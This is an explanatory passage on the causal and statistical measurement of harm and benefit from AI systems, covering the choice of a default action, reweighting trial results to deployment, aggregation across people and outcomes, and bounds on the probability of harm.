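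The motivating example is a self-driving car that will hit a stationary car on a motorway within 8 seconds. Its design standard gives a driver 10 seconds to react, so instead of alerting Bob, the driver, it steers into the safety fence and injures him. Doing nothing would have injured him much more. Suppose the utility is 1 for no injury, 0.5 for hitting the fence and 0 for the collision, and the default utility is 1. The car harmed Bob because hitting the fence caused his injury, which put his utility below the default. If the car's only options were hitting the fence and doing nothing, the harm was not strict, and the manufacturer can argue that it was justified. Bob says that he would have swerved safely if the car had alerted him. If alerting him was an option and he is right about his driving, the harm was strict.

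With doing nothing as the default action, Richens and colleagues' basic definition gives a total harm of zero and a benefit of 0.5. That seems incomplete, since the car's steering injured Bob. Under the rival definition, the injury counts as a harm, and whether it was justified is a separate question.

Beckers and colleagues also raise the case of a doctor who prescribes the standard drug to a patient, who then has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the illness. If following the guidelines is the default, the doctor took the default action and the harm is zero. Richens and colleagues reply that to determine whether the drug harmed the patient, we should compare it with no treatment. I think that's right, but it means analysts can't always use standard practice as the default.

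### Objections to the rival definition

Richens and colleagues answer with their own counterexamples. In one, a soldier is drowning while two enemy sharpshooters watch the river. One will shoot the soldier if his officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. If we hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter didn't fire, a rescue would have saved the soldier, so the officer harmed him according to H1 and H2. But the soldier would have died either way. H3 doesn't prevent this result, because the outcome of attempting a rescue would have been equally bad, not worse.

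The default utility can also hide a loss that someone else makes up. Suppose Bob has $1, Alice steals some money from him through his credit card, and a colleague gives him the same amount out of pity. If the default is the utility of having $1, Bob is not below it, so H1 fails and the theft counts as harmless. To count the full loss, the analyst would have to set the default at $1 plus whatever Alice stole, but it makes little sense to say that Bob could expect to have that much.

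A third objection is that the rival definition compares an action with the best alternative. On that definition, treatment 1 harms 16% of patients, even though it never leaves anyone worse off than no treatment would. Medicine doesn't normally call a drug harmful to a patient just because another drug would have worked better.

H2 can also be hard to compute, because the analyst may have to search through all the alternative actions and all the sets of variables that could be held fixed. Beckers and colleagues prove that deciding whether an action did harm is DP-complete, so it is at least as hard as any problem in the class NP. No known algorithm for it is fast on every large model. They expect this to matter little in practice, because most models will have few variables and many large ones will have symmetries that help. Richens and colleagues respond that even a simple model of drug doses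 has a continuous range of doses and outcomes. For a chatbot, the alternatives include every other text it could have written. An analyst would have to cut these down to a short list, and the choice of list would affect the answer much as the choice of a default action does.

The rival definition also gives up the harm-benefit trade-off. Beckers and colleagues would not regret this much. They prefer to allow a range of outcomes that count as neither harm nor benefit, like a birthday present of about the expected value. (They also doubt that harms to different people should simply be added together.)

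A default utility does not remove the dependence on a chosen baseline either. In the example of the 100 people with back pain, if the chatbot's alternatives are no answer, the previous model's answer and the best available answer, its advice does no harm with a default utility of 50. The expected harm is 4 points with a default utility of 70, and 7 points with 80.

### Is the dependence a defect?

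Richens and colleagues compare "was this action harmful?" with "was this treatment effective?" We can't answer the second question without knowing what the treatment is being compared with, yet nobody thinks this discredits medical trials. *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit*, forthcoming in the philosophy journal *Noûs*, argues for a related view, that a situation raises particular questions about what is good for someone and only some alternatives are relevant to those questions.

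For estimation, this seems right. The net effect in the table ranges from +6 to −7 across defaults, so average effects depend on the default just as harm does. Naming the default makes the question precise, but it can't settle a dispute over which question to ask. Changing the default can even change which of two systems looks more harmful.

Beckers and colleagues describe a dispute in which both sides could agree on every fact and probability and still disagree about the harm. A hospital uses an AI system to read brain scans, and overall it is more accurate than human readers. It misses an operable tumour that a human would probably have found, and the patient dies. The family compares this with what would have happened if a human had read the scan, and concludes that the hospital harmed the patient. The hospital says that using the system is the best policy, so the only fair comparison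 is with outcomes possible under that policy.

Beckers and colleagues also object that if no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. A doctor who only minimised harm would choose no treatment over treatment 2, although treatment 2 raises survival from 50% to 80%. But Richens and colleagues weigh harm against overall utility. With their numbers, no treatment scores higher only if each unit of harm carries an extra penalty of more than 3 units of utility.

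### Who should choose

Richens and colleagues let the practitioner choose the default. Beckers and colleagues say that reasonable people can disagree about it and offer no general method for choosing it. When a developer evaluates its own system, the practitioner usually works for the developer, and the developer has several ways to make the harm look small.

The easiest comparison is between the new model and the old one. In the table, this brings the expected harm down to zero, although 30 of the 100 users would have done better with a clinician. It also makes a new release look good if the previous one was bad. If a developer went further and chose the system's usual behaviour as the default, that behaviour would score zero harm however dangerous it was.

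Leaving out options can also make an action look less harmful. The car's manufacturer does this when it considers only the fence and the collision. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* has a simpler example, in which Veronica pulls Betty out of a fast river and breaks her arm. If the only other option is to let Betty drown, the rescue does no harm. If Veronica could have pulled her out without breaking her arm, the rescue may have done harm. With path-specific harm, the developer can also leave out a causal path. If a chatbot talks someone out of seeing a doctor, its developer might call skipping the visit the user's own decision and count only the direct effects of the advice.

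For these reasons a regulator, or the clinic or school that buys the system, should consult the people the system will affect and then choose the default before anyone sees the results. For a product that people use by choice, a sensible default is whatever they would have done without it. For many medical questions, that is a mixture of searching the web, seeing a clinician and doing nothing. Where someone has a duty to provide a service, the default should be the service they owe. If the parties can't agree, the developer can publish the figures for each default, as in the table, and list the groups that are worse off under each one.

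## Adding up over contexts, people and kinds of outcome

A company that wants one figure for its whole system has to combine the expected harm from many contexts. The overall expected harm is a weighted average:

overall expected harm = Σₓ P(x) Σₐ q(a | x) E[h | a, x]

P(x) is the share of cases that fall in context x, and q(a | x) is how often the system takes action a there. Overall expected benefit has the same form, with b in place of h.

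In the table of eight students, a solution benefits new students by 15 points on average and harms none of them. It harms experienced students by 5 points on average and benefits none of them. If half of all students are new and everyone gets a solution, overall expected harm is ½ × 0 + ½ × 5 = 2.5, as before. The app in the earlier logs showed solutions to 90% of new students and 10% of experienced ones, and its hints harm nobody because a hint is the default. The app's expected harm is ½ × 0.1 × 5 = 0.25 and its expected benefit is ½ × 0.9 × 15 = 6.75, as long as nothing unrecorded influenced who got a solution.

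### Weights from deployment

Suppose the company tests the tutor at a summer school where 90% of students are new to algebra, and the tutor gives every student solutions. Expected harm is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 and expected benefit is 0.9 × 15 = 13.5. The company then launches the tutor in ordinary schools, where only 20% of students are new to algebra. Expected harm is now 0.8 × 5 = 4 and expected benefit is 0.2 × 15 = 3. The expected net effect has fallen from +13 to −1, although the effect of a solution on each kind of student has not changed.

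To correct for this, the analyst weights each trial participant by the context's share in deployment divided by its share in the trial. New students get a weight of 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, and experienced students get 0.8/0.1, or 8. This weighting makes the estimate less precise. In a trial of 1,000 students, the 100 experienced ones carry 80% of the weight, and by a standard approximation the estimate is about as noisy as one from 155 students drawn from the ordinary schools.

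Studies of AI in cancer screening often need this correction, because cancer is rare and researchers add extra cases to their samples. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested an AI system as the first of two readers of mammograms from 220 women. About a fifth of the breasts in the sample had cancer. To estimate results for a population in which 0.6% do, the researchers weighted each breast with cancer by 0.006/s and each healthy breast by 0.994/(1 − s), where s is the share with cancer in the sample.

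We can use their error rates to see how the weights change the result. Per 1,000 breasts in the original sample, replacing the human first reader with the AI system means about 12 more missed cancers and 32 more false alarms. At the population rate, it means about 0.3 more missed cancers and 40 more false alarms. These are net figures, the AI system's failures minus the human reader's. The replacement would add about one missed cancer for every three false alarms in the sample, but only one for every 120 in the population.

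Weights can also change which system looks best. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) tests language models on spotting illicit financial transactions, which make up 0.12% of the full data but roughly a third of a reduced test set. Qwen3.5-397B scores highest on the reduced set, but the much smaller Qwen3.5-35B-A3B comes first when the results are weighted back to the rate in the full data. Its weighted score is only 0.2525%, though, and flagging every transaction would score 0.2460%, so the new ranking is weak evidence that the smaller model is good at the task.

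The right weights also change over time. According to OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*, the share of messages that involve multimedia has risen to 7.8% since the company released a new image generator in April 2026.

### What reweighting assumes

Reweighting assumes that deployment differs from the test data only in its mix of contexts. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) builds this assumption into its definition of a deployment-weighted score. Degtiar and Rose (2021), in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*, list what must hold to reweight an average effect from a trial. The trial must include people from every context found in deployment, and the action and the average effect within each context must be the same in the trial and in deployment.

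Estimating expected harm requires a stronger assumption than estimating the net effect. Suppose that at the summer school, half the experienced students lose 10 points from a solution and the other half lose nothing. In the ordinary schools, three-quarters of the experienced students lose 10 points and a quarter gain 10. The average effect on experienced students is −5 in both places, so reweighting gives the correct net effect. But expected harm among them is 5 at the summer school and 7.5 in the ordinary schools, and reweighting would miss the difference. To rule out such a difference, the analyst must assume that the joint distribution of the two potential outcomes within each context is the same in both places. *One-Step weighting to generalize and transport treatment effect estimates* (2022) states this stronger assumption, although its target is the average effect.

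The assumption can fail because people respond to the mix. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), radiologists read 758 old mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. Without AI, they correctly cleared 67% of the healthy women. In the original screening, where cancer was rare, radiologists had cleared 98% of the same women. An analyst who reweighted the study's results to a population with 0.6% cancer would predict about 325 false alarms per 1,000 women, while the original rate implies about 16.

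Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think that the readers gradually realised how common cancer was among their cases and became quicker to flag it. That is plausible, but the original radiologists also knew about each woman's symptoms and past biopsies, which the study's readers did not, so the change in prevalence may not explain the whole gap. Under either explanation, the answer would still have been badly wrong even with the correct weights.

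Dropout can also bias estimates, especially estimates of harm. Degtiar and Rose describe a trial in which patients with severe side-effects leave, so the remaining data come only from people who didn't have them. The same would happen in a chatbot study if the users most upset by the chatbot stopped answering the surveys. Weighting by age or past usage can't correct for this if the people who left differ from otherwise similar people who stayed.

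### The level at which gains cancel losses

Suppose a user gains 3 points from one session with a chatbot and loses 1 point in another. If we count by session, the harm is 1 and the benefit is 3. If we count by user, we add the two sessions first, so the harm is 0 and the benefit is 2. The net effect is 2 either way.

Netting first can only lower the measured harm or leave it unchanged. For effects d₁ to dₙ,

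max{0, −(d₁ + … + dₙ)} ≤ max{0, −d₁} + … + max{0, −dₙ}

The right-hand side adds up only the losses, while on the left, gains offset some of the losses before we cut off the total at zero. The two sides are equal only if there are no gains or no losses. Offsetting lowers benefit and harm by the same amount, because the difference between them is fixed.

The same rule applies to netting across people. In the table, the expected harm of giving everyone a solution is 2.5 points when counted by student. If we net over all eight students, it is zero, because the average effect is +5. If we net within each context and then average, it is 2.5 again, but only because no experienced student gained. In the ordinary schools, where a quarter of the experienced students gained, netting within the context would reduce their expected harm from 7.5 to 5.

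An analyst can therefore make harm look smaller, without altering any data, by netting gains against losses at a coarser level. Netting across different people is the hardest to defend, since E and F get nothing from the points that A gained. Netting across one person's sessions is more reasonable, because the same person gets the gains and the losses. But suppose a user gains 1 point in each of 50 sessions and loses 40 in another because the chatbot gives her dangerous medical advice. Her total is +10, so the harm counted by user is zero, but most people would still want to know about the advice. It makes sense to report harm by user and list severe losses in single sessions separately.

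Adding up sessions also assumes that they don't affect one another. If the dangerous advice makes her stop using the chatbot, the default for the later sessions is no longer clear. Comparing her whole month with the chatbot to a whole month without it is a cleaner way to estimate harm per user.

Even simple rates depend on whether they count users or messages. In figures that accompanied OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated that about 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, as heise online's *ChatGPT* reported. The share of users is seven times the share of messages. These figures, like any count of bad outcomes, don't measure harm.

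### Different kinds of outcome

The same problem arises when one action affects someone in several ways. Suppose an AI assistant changes four people's weekly hours of free time and their wellbeing, which we score in points. The last two columns of the table combine the two effects at different exchange rates.

| User | Hours gained | Wellbeing points gained | Overall, if a point is worth 1 hour | Overall, if a point is worth 3 hours |
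|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +3 | −1 | +2 | 0 |
| Ben | +1 | −2 | −1 | −5 |
| Carla | +2 | +1 | +3 | +5 |
| Dev | −1 | +2 | +1 | +5 |
| Expected harm | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Expected benefit | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Net effect | +1.25 | 0 | +1.25 | +1.25 |

If a point is worth one hour, we can add the separate accounts for time and wellbeing. Harm is then 0.25 + 0.75 = 1 and benefit is 2.25. With one overall utility, harm is only 0.25 and benefit is 1.5, because Ana's three extra hours offset her lost point and Dev's gain in wellbeing offsets his lost hour. The net effect is 1.25 in both cases.

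The overall harm figure doesn't show Ana's loss of wellbeing, and it also depends on the exchange rate. In this example, expected harm is five times as high when a point is worth three hours. The net effect doesn't show this difference, because it stays at 1.25 hours at any exchange rate when average wellbeing doesn't change. An analyst who reports only the overall harm should at least show it for several exchange rates.

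Keeping separate accounts of harm and benefit avoids the need for an exchange rate, but it hides who ends up worse off overall. Ana, Ben and Dev each lose something, and a reader couldn't tell from the harm figures alone that only Ben might regret having the assistant. Separate accounts can also make a worthwhile trade look harmful. A surgeon's patients all lose some blood, but few would count that as a harm if the operation saved their lives.

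Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study shows what separate accounts look like with real data. The radiologists read the same mammograms again six weeks later, this time with an AI system's advice. They missed 39 cancers that they had found without it and found 16 that they had missed, a net loss of 23. They also raised 71 fewer false alarms and took an average of 13 seconds per mammogram instead of 21. No single number can combine these without a decision about how many false alarms are as bad as one missed cancer. (Some of the 39 and the 16 are probably just inconsistency, since a radiologist may judge the same image differently on another day.)

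### Summing over people

So far we have added up harms to different people as though only the total mattered. In the 2023 conference version of *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues argue that adding up everyone's expected harm can give counterintuitive or inappropriate answers, and they look to decision theory for alternatives.

*On Modeling Human Perceptions of Allocation Policies with Uncertain Outcomes* (Heidari, Barocas and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple case in which total expected harm isn't enough to choose between the options. One unit of harm has to fall on someone in a group of 100. It could go to Bob for certain, a coin flip could decide between Bob and Chloe, three people could share the risk, or all 100 could enter a lottery. Total expected harm is 1 in every case, yet most people don't regard the options as equivalent. Choosing Bob for certain seems unfair, and the lottery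 makes all 100 people worry.

Heidari and colleagues study probability weighting as an alternative. People tend to treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller, so this method replaces each person's probability of harm, p, with a perceived probability, w(p), before summing. The last column below uses a curve that the economist Drazen Prelec proposed, w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^0.65).

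| Who bears the risk | Total expected harm | Total perceived harm |
|---|---|---|
| One person, for certain | 1 | 1.00 |
| Two people, 1 in 2 each | 1 | 0.91 |
| Three people, 1 in 3 each | 1 | 1.04 |
| All 100 people, 1 in 100 each | 1 | 6.73 |

The coin flip between two people has the lowest perceived harm, and the lottery has by far the highest. For benefits, the same kind of curve makes giving everyone a small chance more attractive, which may be part of the appeal of lottery tickets.

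Heidari and colleagues use this to explain a change to the American military draft. Men once didn't know, from age 18 until they turned 26, whether they would be called up. The government then put 20-year-olds first in line, which concentrated the risk on fewer people at a time without changing the number of men it needed. The Selective Service System, which runs the draft, had described the long uncertainty as a drawback of the old arrangement.

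But this is an account of how people perceive risk, and Heidari and colleagues say they aren't recommending any way of allocating it. There is also a practical objection to using perceived harm to evaluate an AI system, which is that it depends on how much the developer knows, even when the same people lose the same amounts. In the earlier example of 100 people with back pain, the chatbot's advice left the 20 people with ulcers 10 points worse off each than no answer would have. If the developer doesn't know who has an ulcer, everyone faces a 1 in 5 chance of harm. If the chatbot asks about ulcers and gives the same advice anyway, 20 people face certain harm and 80 face none. Expected harm averages 2 points per person in both cases, but perceived harm differs.

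### The worst-affected share

Another summary from the study of risk depends on how large each person's loss is. Kallus (2022), in *Treatment Effect Risk*, proposes the average effect on the worst-affected share of people. We rank everyone by the action's effect on them and average the effects over the bottom share α. In finance, the same calculation on an investor's returns is called conditional value at risk.

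The effects of a solution on the eight students, from worst to best, are −10, −10, 0, 0, +10, +10, +20 and +20. The average effect is −10 for the worst-affected quarter, −5 for the worst-affected half, 0 for the worst-affected three-quarters and +5 for everyone. Two of the eight students are harmed, so the probability of harm is 25%. When α, the worst-affected group's share of the students, equals the probability of harm, multiplying α by the group's average loss gives the expected harm, which here is 0.25 × 10 = 2.5.

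With two-valued outcomes, as Kallus shows in *What's the Harm?*, the worst-affected average follows from the probability of harm, F, and the average effect, T:

average effect on the worst-affected share α = max{−1, −F/α, 1 + (T − 1)/α}

For the two treatments with the same recovery rate, T is 0.3. F is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2, so the average effect on the worst-affected fifth is 0 for treatment 1 and −0.5 for treatment 2. This average gives no information beyond F and T in such cases, but it becomes useful when losses vary in size. The table compares three systems with 1,000 users each. All three cause a total loss of 500 points, and nobody gains.

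| System | Expected harm | Probability of harm | Worst-affected 0.5% | Worst-affected 5% | Worst-affected 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 users lose 1 point each | 0.5 | 50% | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 50 users lose 10 points each | 0.5 | 5% | −1​0 | −10 | −1 |
| 5 users lose 100 points each | 0.5 | 0.5% | −100 | −10 | −1 |

All three systems have the same expected harm. The third has the lowest probability of harm but ranks last on harm to the worst-affected 0.5%. The second and third tie on harm to the worst-affected 5%, and all three tie at 50%. Because the ranking depends on the share α, anyone who reports this summary should show it for several shares.

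A defender of expected harm might reply that if losing 100 points is more than 100 times as bad as losing one, the utility scale is wrong and the analyst should fix it. Fixing the scale accounts for how bad a loss is for the person who suffers it, but it doesn't settle whether five people should each lose 100 points to spare 500 people a loss of one point each, which is a question of fairness. How much weight to give harm when using the estimates to choose between actions is a further question.

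Nobody can observe the effect on each person, so an analyst has to rank contexts by their average effects instead. Kallus proves that this can make the worst-affected people look better off than they are, but never worse off. For the eight students, the two contexts have average effects of +15 and −5, so the worst-affected quarter appears to lose 5 points when it loses 10.

Kallus applies the method to a French experiment with job counselling, using a hypothetical switch from privately run to publicly run services. The switch would raise the share of people back in work within six months by 1.22 percentage points, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.35 to 2.8. But he finds, at 90% confidence, a group containing 56% of participants for whom the average effect is negative. Some people in that group may still gain, so the finding doesn't show that 56% of participants would lose out. It also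 depends on how finely he divides the participants. When he uses only age, whether they dropped out of high school, African national origin and whether they live in the Paris region, he detects no significant risk.

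## What outcome data can establish

A company tests its AI tutor on a large number of students. It flips a coin to decide whether the tutor gives each student a hint or a worked solution, and half the students in each group pass a test the next week. The average effect of giving a solution instead of a hint is therefore zero. Either of the two populations in the table would produce this result.

| Type of student | Population 1 | Population 2 |
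|---|---|---|
| Passes either way | 50% | 0% |
| Passes only after a hint (harmed by a solution) | 0% | 50% |
| Passes only after a solution (benefits from it) | 0% | 50% |
| Fails either way | 50% | 0% |

The first two rows add up to the pass rate after a hint, and the first and third add up to the pass rate after a solution. Both rates are 50% in both populations. A trial measures only these two rates, so its results would be the same whether solutions harm no students or half of them. The probability of harm is not identified, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not reveal it. It could be anything from 0 to 50%. For example, if passing after a hint had no bearing on passing after a solution, a quarter of the students would fall in each row.

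Kallus, who starts from a similar A/B test, proves that outcome data identify the probability of harm if and only if, in every context where the two policies differ, at least one of the two actions leads to the same outcome for everybody. If all experienced students pass after a hint, then every experienced student who fails after a solution was harmed, and the company only has to count them. But people who look alike in the data rarely all have the same outcome, and Kallus calls the exceptions degenerate cases.

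### Bounds from an experiment

The data rule out some values of H, the probability of harm, and B, the probability of benefit. Let p₀ be the share of people who succeed under the default action and p₁ the share who succeed under the system's action.

- Everyone harmed would have succeeded under the default, so H can't exceed p₀.
- Everyone harmed fails under the action, so H can't exceed 1 − p₁.
- Benefit minus harm equals the average effect, so H = B − (p₁ − p₀). Since B can't be negative, H is at least p₀ − p₁.

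Putting these together gives

max{0, p₀ − p₁} ≤ H ≤ min{p₀, 1 − p₁}

These bounds are sharp, meaning no narrower range would be correct without further information. For any H in the range, we can fill in the table above without a negative entry: p₀ − H pass either way, H pass only under the default, p₁ − p₀ + H pass only under the action, and 1 − p₁ − H fail either way.

Much of the debate about harm in medicine uses a trial that Mueller and Pearl invented, in which 49% of patients recover with a drug and 21% recover without it. The average effect is 0.28. Harm, the share of patients who would recover only without the drug, is at least 0, because 0.21 − 0.49 is negative. It is at most 0.21, the smaller of the share who recover without the drug (0.21) and the share who don't recover with it (0.51). Benefit is harm plus the average effect, so it is between 0.28 and 0.49. The drug may save 28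 patients in every 100 and kill none, or it may save 49 and kill 21.

Sampling error does not cause the gap between 0 and 0.21. With 1,000 patients in each arm, sampling error would add about 2.5 percentage points of uncertainty to the upper bound. Four times as many patients would halve that uncertainty but would not narrow the gap.

The gap equals the smallest of four numbers, the success and failure rates in the two arms, so it is narrow when one outcome is rare. If 0.5% of a chatbot's users have a mental health crisis with the current version and 0.5% with the new version, the new version causes a crisis in at most 0.5% of users. But it could still have caused every crisis in its arm while preventing as many that would have happened with the current version.

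The bounds also don't depend on whether a person's outcome under each action was settled in advance. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, study models in which chance remains even after every cause is fixed. They prove that without further assumptions, these models allow exactly the same combinations of outcomes as ordinary causal models, so the bounds are the same too. (Assumptions about how the action works can narrow them, and the two kinds of model support different assumptions.)

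### Bounds within contexts

A trial usually records something about each participant before the system acts. The analyst can then compute bounds separately in each context and average them. In the next example, half the students are new to algebra and half are experienced.

| | Pass after a hint | Pass after a solution | Probability of harm | Probability of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New students | 10% | 60% | 0 to 10% | 50% to 60% |
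| Experienced students | 90% | 70% | 20% to 30% | 0 to 10% |
| Average of the two rows | 50% | 65% | 10% to 20% | 25% to 35% |
| Bounds from overall pass rates alone | 50% | 65% | 0 to 35% | 15% to 50% |

Giving students solutions instead of hints raises the overall pass rate by 15 points, and the overall rates are consistent with no student being harmed. But the pass rate among experienced students falls from 90% to 70%, so at least 20% of them would pass after a hint but fail after a solution. Experienced students make up half the population, so solutions harm at least 10% of all students. Gains among new students don't lower this bound, because it counts only the students who are harmed.

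The upper bound falls for a similar reason. On the overall figures, a solution could harm up to 35% of students, because 35% fail after receiving one. But most of those failures are among new students, and 90% of new students also fail after a hint, so few of them could have failed because they received a solution instead of a hint.

In symbols, with p₀(x) and p₁(x) for the success rates in context x, the bounds are

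average of max{0, p₀(x) − p₁(x)} ≤ H ≤ average of min{p₀(x), 1 − p₁(x)}

Kallus proves that these bounds are also sharp. If the analyst knows the success rates exactly, more detailed contexts can narrow the bounds but never widen them.

The lower bound is above zero only if the action lowers the success rate in some context, which Sarvet and Stensrud call interventionist harm. For two-valued outcomes, the harm that a trial can prove is therefore the interventionist harm added up over contexts. A trial cannot prove any harm beyond that, because gains in the same context offset it.

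### Adding records of people's own choices

Records of what people chose for themselves can narrow the bounds further, even when hidden causes make those records useless for estimating an average effect. Mueller and Pearl show this with their earlier example, in which 10% of patients die with the drug and 10% without it. Suppose that outside the trial, patients choose whether to take the drug and all survive. If the drug did nothing, 10% would have died whatever they chose. So the drug must affect whether some patients survive, and those patients must be choosing the option that is safe for them.

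They then apply the same idea to the trial with recovery rates of 49% and 21%, which are the same for men and women. When the drug is on sale, 70% of each sex choose to take it. Among men, 70% of those who take it recover, and so do 70% of those who avoid it. Among women, 27% of those who take it recover, compared with 70% of those who avoid it.

Out of every 100 men, 70 choose the drug, and 49 of them recover. The trial showed that 49 of every 100 men would recover if all of them took the drug, so none of the 30 who avoid it would have recovered with it. Of those 30, 21 recover without the drug. The trial showed that only 21 of every 100 men would recover if none of them took it, so none of the 70 who choose it would have recovered without it. The table gives the results of the same subtraction for both sexes, rounded to whole people.

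| Out of 100 men or 100 women | Recover with the drug | Recover without it | Harmed | Benefited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 men who choose it | 49 | 0 | 0 | 49 |
| 30 men who avoid it | 0 | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| 70 women who choose it | 19 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| 30 women who avoid it | 30 | 21 | 0 | 9 |

The drug kills 21% of men and no women, although the trial found no difference between the sexes. The method groups people by whether they would choose the drug. The records give the success rate with the drug for those who chose it and without the drug for those who avoided it. Subtracting each group's contribution from the trial's totals gives the other two rates, which are for choosers without the drug and avoiders with it. Computing the bounds in each group and averaging them yields the bounds that Jin Tian and Judea Pearl published in 2000.

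The answers are exact here only because Mueller and Pearl picked numbers that put a rate of 0 or 100% in every row, which satisfies Kallus's condition. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, give an example with the same trial in which the extra records leave harm and benefit undetermined. Watson and Beckers invent another, in which 70% of patients choose the drug and 40% of those recover, while 47% of those who avoid it recover. By subtraction, 10% of choosers would recover without the drug and 70% of avoiders would recover with it. Harm is then at most 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.16, and benefit lies between 0.28 and 0.44. The trial alone gives a range of 0 to 0.21 for harm, so the extra records narrow it only slightly.

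The records help only if students' choices are related to how well they would do. Suppose panicking students ask for the full solution and calm ones ask for a hint. This biases estimates made from the records alone, but it also separates students into two groups that may respond differently, and trial data make it possible to use that difference to narrow the bounds. If students chose at random, both groups would have the same pass rates given the same help, and the records would not narrow the bounds.

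This method assumes that the trial and the records cover the same population, and that each person's outcome under an action is the same whether they chose the action or were assigned it at random. Mueller and Pearl concede that medical researchers rarely accept this, because being in a trial creates fears and expectations and because trials recruit patients by strict health criteria. The assumption is easier to believe for an app that runs its tests on ordinary users without changing anything else. The app could also ask each student which kind of help they want, record the answer with the rest of the context, and still assign the help at random. Sarvet and Stensrud accept combining trial data with records, but note that using people's intended choices in future decisions also requires assuming that the way people choose stays the same.

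### Kallus's estimator

With two contexts, an analyst can count how many students pass in each. When contexts are defined by age, past marks, time of day and 20 other characteristics, almost every student has a different context, so the analyst has to predict the success rates with a statistical model. The obvious method, called a plug-in estimate, is to put these predictions directly into the formulas for the bounds, but then any error in the model also affects the bounds.

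Kallus's estimator for two-valued outcomes corrects for this:

1. Split the users into several groups, such as five.
2. Set one group aside. Use the others to train models that predict each user's chance of success under each action, and whether the action raises or lowers that chance. If the system didn't choose its actions at random, also train a model of how likely it was to take each one.
3. For each user in the group set aside, correct the predictions using the outcome that user actually had.
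4. Work out the user's contribution to each bound. For the lower bound, this is the corrected loss if the models predict that the action lowers the user's chance of success, and zero otherwise. For the upper bound, it is either the corrected chance of success under the default or the corrected chance of failure under the action, whichever the models predict to be smaller.
5. Repeat until each group has been set aside once. Average the contributions, and use their spread to calculate a confidence interval.

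Splitting the data matters because a flexible model partly memorises its training data, so its predictions for the people in that data look more accurate than they are.

The correction in the third step, for the chance of success under the action, is

corrected chance = prediction + (A / e) × (Y − prediction)

A is 1 if the user got the action and 0 otherwise, e is the probability of getting it, and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Suppose the model predicts that 80% of the experienced students pass after a solution, when the true rate is 70%. If a coin flip decides whether each student gets a solution or a hint, e is 0.5. Students who got a solution and passed score 0.8 + 0.2/0.5 = 1.2, and those who got one and failed score 0.8 − 0.8/0.5 = −0.8. Weighting these scores by 70% and 30% gives an average of 0.6. Students who got a hint score 0.8, the model's prediction. The average over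 both halves is 0.7, which is the true rate.

A plug-in estimate based on the wrong prediction would put the loss among experienced students at 10 points instead of 20. The corrected estimate is right on average because the company knows the probabilities of its own coin flip. If the analyst has only logs, the correction still works if either the model of the system's choices or the model of outcomes is accurate, but not if both are wrong.

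The models can also misjudge whether an action helps or hurts in a given context. In the example with new and experienced students, the true lower bound on harm is 10%. If the models wrongly predict that solutions help experienced students, those students contribute zero and the estimated lower bound falls to zero. If the models wrongly predict that solutions hurt new students, the corrected loss for new students is −50 points, and the average drops to (20 − 50)/2 = −15%. Both mistakes make the lower bound too low, and mistakes of this kind make the upper bound too high because they lead to using the larger of the two figures. The estimated range is wider than necessary, but it still contains the true harm.

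The estimator's most useful property is that, in large samples, a company that misjudges who gains and who loses will not report a positive lower bound on harm when there is no harm. In a small sample, chance can still push the estimate too high. The confidence intervals also become unreliable if the action has almost no effect in a large share of contexts, because the direction of the effect is then hard to determine.

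### The simulation and the re-employment study

Kallus tests the estimator on simulated people with seven characteristics and varies how well those characteristics predict success. When they predict nothing, the exact bounds on harm are 0 and 50%, as in the A/B test at the start. As they become more predictive, both bounds approach 25%. The simulation doesn't specify how each person's two outcomes are related, so any value between the bounds fits the simulated data equally well, and there is no true probability of harm to compare with the estimates.

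Real characteristics are rarely so informative. Kallus also applies the method to the French job-counselling experiment, again counting a return to work within six months as a success. He considers three switches, one from private to public counselling and one from standard benefits to each kind of counselling. The average effect of each switch is positive, so without any information about participants, the lower bound on harm is zero for all three.

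When Kallus adds the characteristics recorded before the programme, all three lower bounds and the lower ends of their confidence intervals rise above zero. Some people must therefore have stayed unemployed under the new programme who would have found work under the old one. Kallus acknowledges that the characteristics are not very informative and narrow the bounds only somewhat.

The finding proves that some harm occurred, but if the lower bound is just above zero, the switch may have harmed very few people. The finding also doesn't show who was harmed. Kallus suggests looking at the people for whom the predicted average effect is negative, since the lower bound comes entirely from them. Some of them may still have gained, though, and some of the people harmed may be in groups that gained on average.

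### How many people lose on a graded scale

When outcomes lie on a scale, an action can harm someone without turning success into failure. Let F₁(t) be the share of people who would score t or less under the action and F₀(t) the share who would under the default, with higher scores better. The bounds on the probability of harm are then

lower bound = the largest value of F₁(t) − F₀(t) at any score t, or zero if it is never positive

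upper bound = 1 − the largest value of F₀(t) − F₁(t) at any score t, or 1 if it is never positive

These are called Makarov bounds. The lower bound follows from the argument used earlier for the housing vouchers, and the upper bound applies the same argument to gains. If 70% of people would score 50 or less under the default and only 30% would under the action, at least 40% are better off under the action, so it harms at most 60%. Computing the bounds within each context and then averaging them narrows them, as it does for two-valued outcomes.

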